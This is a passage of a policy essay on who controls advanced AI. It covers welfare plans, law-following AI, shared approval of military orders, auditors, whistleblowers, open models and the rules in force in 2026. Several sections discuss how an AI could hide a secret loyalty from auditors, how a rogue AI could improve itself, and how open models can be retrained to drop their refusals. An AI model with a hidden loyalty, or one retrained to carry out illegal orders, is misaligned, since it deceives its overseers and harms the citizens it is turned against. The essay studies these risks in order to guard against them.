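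Anthropic followed in June with a plan that depends on the unemployment rate. As The Decoder describes it, capital accounts for newborns and wage insurance would start at about 5% unemployment, and more generous unemployment benefits at about 10%. New taxes, basic income and wealth funds would be options only if unemployment rose above its historic highs. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic says it is less certain about the right answers at that level. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested funding a basic income by taxing "relevant companies" or raising capital gains tax, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic CEO Floats Tax on AI Firms to Fund Universal Income* (2026).

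Like Hall's trigger, this one could miss people who stop looking for work. By the time unemployment reached a record, workers might also have too little leverage to make anyone carry out the last part of the plan. Trump accounts are tiny by comparison, but children will own something before the need arises.

### People in countries without AI companies

Sanders' dividend would go to people in America, although AI could displace workers anywhere. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues, 2026) points out that workers in poorer countries do much of the low-paid data work behind AI, while a few companies in rich countries receive most of the value. A call-centre worker in Manila could lose her job to an American company's AI and have no claim on that company or vote in American elections.

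Her government could tax AI services that people buy in the Philippines, even if the company has no office there. This is one advantage of consumption taxes, but a poor country wouldn't collect much if its people had little to spend. A more powerful government could also oppose the tax. Canada dropped a tax on large digital companies in June 2025 after Trump broke off trade talks over it.

Trammell recommends that poor countries buy shares in AI companies before automation goes much further, but they have little money to buy them with. If a country with an average income of $1,000 invested 2% of it every year at a 7% return, it would have about $820 per person after 20 years. Paying out 5% of that a year would give each person $41. If AI raised the return to 20%, the country would have about $3,730 per person and could pay each of them $187 a year. Its ownership of the shares would also depend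 on foreign courts and governments. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of its central bank's reserves. They had a strong reason, but the freeze shows that a country can lose access to its foreign assets if its relations with the governments that control them break down.

Rich countries could easily afford to help. If the US economy became five times as large, 1% of its output would provide about $1,900 a year for each of the roughly 800 million people who now live in extreme poverty, which the World Bank defines as living on less than $3 a day. In 2024, the main donor countries gave only 0.33% of their national income in aid, and the total fell that year. Poor countries can offer something in return while companies still want their workers, customers or minerals, but under full automation many would have little to offer except minerals. Trammell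 and Patel call large transfers between countries an even more utopian hope than a global capital tax.

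## Legal and technical limits on those who control AI

Stopping a president who tells an AI police force to arrest his critics would require rules that bind whoever gives the AI its orders, and someone able to enforce them. Without these, even a person with a secure income and shares in every AI company could not stop him.

### AI that refuses unlawful orders

American soldiers and federal employees have a duty to refuse unconstitutional orders, and Fisher wants AI to have the same duty. He would make it unconstitutional for anyone to build, or for the government to use, human-level AI that doesn't respect the Constitution and the courts' reading of it. In his short story set in 2030, a president tells the AI that runs the FBI to make a case against his opponents, and the AI answers that this would be illegal. Cullen O'Keefe, who worked on the windfall clause, and other legal scholars made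 a similar proposal called "law-following AI" in 2025.

Law-following AI would replace a restraint that disappears when machines take over from soldiers and officials, who can refuse illegal orders. AI companies would have to train their models to follow the law, and courts would have to settle what the law requires. A ruler who controlled the legislature could get around this restraint by changing the law. In apartheid South Africa, a law-following AI would have enforced the pass laws more thoroughly than any police force. A ruler could also divide an illegal plan into steps that each look legal, such as listing addresses, hiring buses and closing a road.

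Obeying the law does not settle who may forbid uses of AI that are legal but dangerous. Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous lethal weapons. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon insisted on using the model for any lawful purpose and would not let a private vendor decide which lawful uses to allow. In February 2026, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label that governments had previously used only for foreign adversaries.

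Two courts then reached different results under different laws. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* reports that in August, California judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon could choose another supplier but had illegally punished Anthropic for criticising it. In September an appeals court in Washington upheld a separate designation two to one, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The majority accepted that Anthropic meant well, but thought that because the company builds restrictions into Claude, the Pentagon could reasonably fear it would block work the military considered necessary and authorised.

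The Pentagon has a fair point that nobody elected Anthropic to decide how the military fights. But if a company loses its military contracts for refusing certain uses of its AI, the military will buy from companies that don't refuse. A law that bound every supplier would deal with both problems, since elected legislators would choose the forbidden uses and no company could win business by allowing them.

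### Orders that need several approvals

Two officers must act together to launch an American nuclear missile, but they only confirm that the order is genuine. The president alone decides whether to give it. Shared control can restrain a ruler only if it covers the decision as well as its execution.

Suppose a military AI needs approval from a ministry, a court and a committee of legislators. A would-be dictator has a 20% chance of controlling each of them, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly blocking a legitimate order. If these chances are independent, the choice of rule matters a great deal:

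| Rule | Dictator gets his order approved | Army loses a legitimate order |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough, from a body chosen in advance | 20% | 5% |
| Any two of the three must approve | 10% | Less than 1% |
| All three must approve | 0.8% | 14% |

If he appoints the members of all three bodies, the chances are no longer independent, and requiring more approvals may hardly protect anyone.

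Fisher proposes giving Congress AI as capable as the president's and equal computing power. Congress could see everything the executive's AI received, reasoned and produced, and could quickly stop paying for its computing if it broke the law. Congress now relies partly on inspectors general, who investigate federal agencies from inside, but the president can dismiss them, and Trump dismissed about 17 in January 2025. AI inspectors that both branches had vetted would be harder to remove, but a Congress run by the president's own party might ignore what they found. Legislators might also hesitate to switch off the army's AI during a war, even if the president was behaving badly.

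### Auditors and whistleblowers

An AI could pass every ordinary test and still have a secret loyalty to someone who helped build it. Fisher argues that auditors can't rule this out by examining the finished model, so they also need to see its training data and how the company trained it. Companies worry that auditors will leak their secrets, which is why Anthropic redacted METR's assessment.

Fisher proposes an AI auditor that inspects everything and, if it finds nothing wrong, forgets what it saw. People would have to trust the auditor, so they would check the first one while humans still do much of the work of building AI, and each trusted generation would then check the next. AI systems from several independent companies would also check one another, so that one corrupted system couldn't corrupt the rest. This would work less well if they had all learned the same flaw from similar training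 data. The plan also has to start soon, because it depends on human engineers who could notice and report a plot.

Human auditors have a different weakness, in that they may be lenient with the companies that pay them. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from the energy company Enron in 2000 while approving accounts that hid Enron's debts. An AI company that chooses and pays its own auditor can get the same leniency. In June 2026, two members of Congress, the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill on AI audits. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) reports that licensed auditors would inspect the largest AI developers every six months, with full access to records, staff and systems. Fines could reach $1 million a day for each violation. For a company with $50 billion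 in annual revenue, one such fine every day for a year would total less than 1% of that revenue.

Whistleblowers can reveal abuses that auditors don't know to look for, provided courts protect them from dismissal. The June draft included such protection. California's law on advanced AI already protects staff who report catastrophic risks, but it defines these mainly by deaths and property damage, so an engineer who found that a model secretly favoured the chief executive might have to rely on other laws. Whistleblower protection will matter less as AI takes over the engineers' work, because there will be fewer people to notice abuses.

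### Competition, public control and open models

Competition law can stop one company from becoming everyone's only supplier of AI. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) demanded information about the billions that Amazon, Google and Microsoft had invested in OpenAI and Anthropic. The agency's chair, Lina Khan, wanted to know whether the deals gave dominant firms undue influence (O'Brien, 2024, *FTC opens investigation into Big Tech's partnerships with leading AI startups*). The agency published a staff report a year later, and the companies remained closely tied. Competition law is slow, and it does little to restrain rulers, because a government that broke up an AI company could still buy from all the resulting companies.

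Public ownership can strengthen those who control AI. Officials who control a company's shares can overrule directors who would harm the public, but they can also overrule directors who resist them. A president can sometimes overrule directors without owning shares. On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's board said it did not intend to bring back its chief executive, Jensen Huang, who had resigned in a scandal. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed the directors, who reinstated him within a week.

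Open-weight models offer some protection from both companies and governments, because nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have copied. Drago and Laine worry about a period when AI that can do a skilled job costs around $20,000 a year. Employers could afford to replace workers with it, but the workers couldn't afford to pay for it themselves. Open models would help push that price down.

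But anyone who can download a model can retrain it to do things its developer taught it to refuse. A terrorist could remove its refusal to help make a pathogen. A president whose supplier insisted on law-following AI could instead have his engineers retrain an open model to carry out illegal orders. So a country that wanted both open models and law-following AI would need a law against the government using altered models, and inspectors to check that it didn't.

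Fisher's compromise is to keep open AI weaker than the best closed systems. Open AI should reason well enough to help citizens understand what their government is doing, but not well enough to build weapons of mass destruction or break into secure computers. He also wants developers to publish its training data and methods so that outsiders can check whom it serves. The government would then always have stronger AI than its critics, and would probably also set the limit on how capable their AI could be.

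### An AI assistant for every citizen

Fisher, like Drago and Laine, wants each person to have an AI that works for them. Such an AI would have told the woman who lost her stipend about the appeal deadline. It could also read every new bill and warn her about the parts that affect her. Fisher would guarantee everyone an amount of computing power that they could not sell or sign away, much as people can't sell themselves into slavery.

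An AI assistant would protect its user only if its supplier had to put the user's interests first. Legislators could give the supplier duties like those a lawyer owes a client, but courts would have to enforce them, and biased advice is hard to detect. A government that supplied the computing power could also cut off its critics.

Drago and Laine also support Kulveit and colleagues' idea of "digital advocates", AI models of what people value that policymakers could consult. These could give quiet or busy people more influence. But an official who knows exactly what citizens want can still ignore them, and a secret police force would find a detailed model of each citizen's opinions useful. Fisher's other suggestion, which carries less of this risk, is to use AI to organise large numbers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly chosen people debate policy. Legislators would still have to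 give the assemblies some power to make decisions.

### Avert, diffuse, democratise

Drago and Laine combine many of these ideas in a programme to avert catastrophes, diffuse AI widely and democratise institutions. They start with catastrophes because they expect a deadly AI attack to lead to emergency powers that governments would never give up. They oppose handing AI to a single national project or a global regulator for the same reason. They point out that Lenin's followers promised a temporary dictatorship, but it led to Stalin's rule.

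Instead, they would make the world harder to attack. Governments would fund crash programmes like Operation Warp Speed, the American effort to develop Covid vaccines quickly. These programmes could, for example, monitor sewage for new pathogens or use AI to rewrite old, insecure software. Governments would also require companies that make custom DNA to check their customers.

AI could then spread with less danger. At first, companies would concentrate on tools that make people more productive, so that states and employers still benefited from investing in people. Later, each person would have AI agents that earned money using that person's knowledge and judgement. The law would forbid AI to own assets or sit on company boards. Governments would democratise institutions by tightening the rules on campaign finance and corruption and by speeding up courts and legislatures, which might otherwise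 take months to react to an executive that acts within minutes.

The programme may need more time than people have. In April 2025 Drago and Laine calculated from the trend at the time that AI would take almost seven years to reliably complete month-long software tasks. They also noted that the fastest-growing AI start-up was Cursor, whose coding tool left a human in charge. By METR's measure, progress at Anthropic has since become almost twice as fast. If growth in task length sped up by the same factor, the seven years would become less than four. Anthropic says Claude already writes over 90% of the company's code. Drago and Laine expected breakthroughs to shorten the wait, and they present human-enhancing tools as a way to gain time rather than a permanent answer.

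Supporters of central control doubt that defences would be ready before dangerous AI spread. Drago and Laine partly agree. They write that if a rogue AI could improve itself extremely quickly, the priority would be to make sure that nobody ever created one. But they think slower improvement is more likely, and that a world full of capable AI could then fight back. Their case for spreading AI therefore depends heavily on their forecast of slower improvement, which has become less certain since they made it.

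The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt shares the aims of the usual remedies for the intelligence curse, but argued in 2025 that they were probably not the best ones. He suggested requiring AI companies to let outsiders adapt their models, so that people could have AI representatives aligned with them rather than with the company. This would give citizens access to the strongest models without companies having to publish the weights, but a company or government could still cut them off.

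### Guarantees made in time

Drago and Laine suggest that constitutions could require governments to meet everyone's basic needs. Voters have the best chance of winning such a guarantee while the state still needs their work. In the United States, an amendment needs the approval of two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states, so a guarantee would be very hard to repeal but also very hard to pass. The country last amended its constitution in 1992.

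South Africa's 1996 constitution promises access to housing, health care, food, water and social security. In 2000 Irene Grootboom, who had been living in a makeshift shelter, won a case in the Constitutional Court over the state's failure to help people in desperate need. The judges required the state only to provide a reasonable programme within its means, and Grootboom died in 2008 still waiting for a house.

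A guarantee also depends on the people or machines that carry out court orders. If AI ran the payments and had to follow the courts, it could refuse an illegal cut more reliably than a nervous official. If it obeyed only the ruler, judges would have no way to enforce their rulings. Fisher wants the limits in place before governments automate because he fears citizens won't have the power to add them later.

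### The rules of 2026

Most current rules deal with accidents, misuse or harm to customers and workers. Few would stop an owner or ruler whose AI worked as he intended.

| Rule | Main requirements | Who enforces it | Does it limit concentrated power? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee | Nobody, because it is voluntary | No |
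| California's law on advanced AI | Published safety plans, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers | The state's attorney general | Slightly, through whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety plans, and incident reports within 72 hours | State officials | Hardly |
| Illinois's law on AI in employment | No discriminatory use of AI, and notice to workers | State officials and courts | Only employers' power over workers |
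| EU AI Act | Bans on social scoring, limits on live facial recognition by police, and risk assessments for the most powerful models | The European Commission and national authorities | Partly, but it exempts military and national-security uses |
| FTC inquiry | Documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy | The FTC | No, because it concerns consumer protection |

Trump signed the AI Responsibility Accord with the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The companies agreed to monitor their models for dangerous cyber, biological and chemical abilities and to prevent unintended hacking, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* reports that the accord doesn't name a common auditor or testing method. Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*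 reports that the companies have since agreed to hire auditors by 31 December 2026 and set minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027. None of this would prevent a company from building AI loyal to its chief executive, or a president from using AI against his opponents.

In October the FTC issued subpoenas to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* notes that the agency's chairman also sits on the White House's AI task force, which seems more concerned with American leadership in AI than with regulating it. Eight state attorneys general had sued OpenAI under consumer-protection laws the day before. State attorneys general don't answer to the president, so they are useful as separate enforcers even when their states' laws are narrow.

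In March, the White House asked Congress to bar states from regulating AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026). The June draft would have blocked such state laws for three years. One national standard would be simpler for companies, but citizens would have fewer places to turn if the federal government failed to act.

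The November 2026 elections made that outcome less likely. Democrats won both houses of Congress, and Lau and colleagues cite an exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. The exit poll's question was very different from the one in the April poll that Hall used, but voters may be reacting sooner than he expected. Trahan is now reworking another bill, the FRONTIER Act, so that it would override only state laws weaker than its own rules. It would also require audits when AI systems help to build their successors.

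Democrats also plan to investigate how federal agencies use AI for surveillance, which bears more directly on concentrated power than anything in the accord. With 56 Senate seats, they will lack the 60 votes that most bills need and the 67 needed to override a veto, but they can hold hearings and issue subpoenas without the president's signature.
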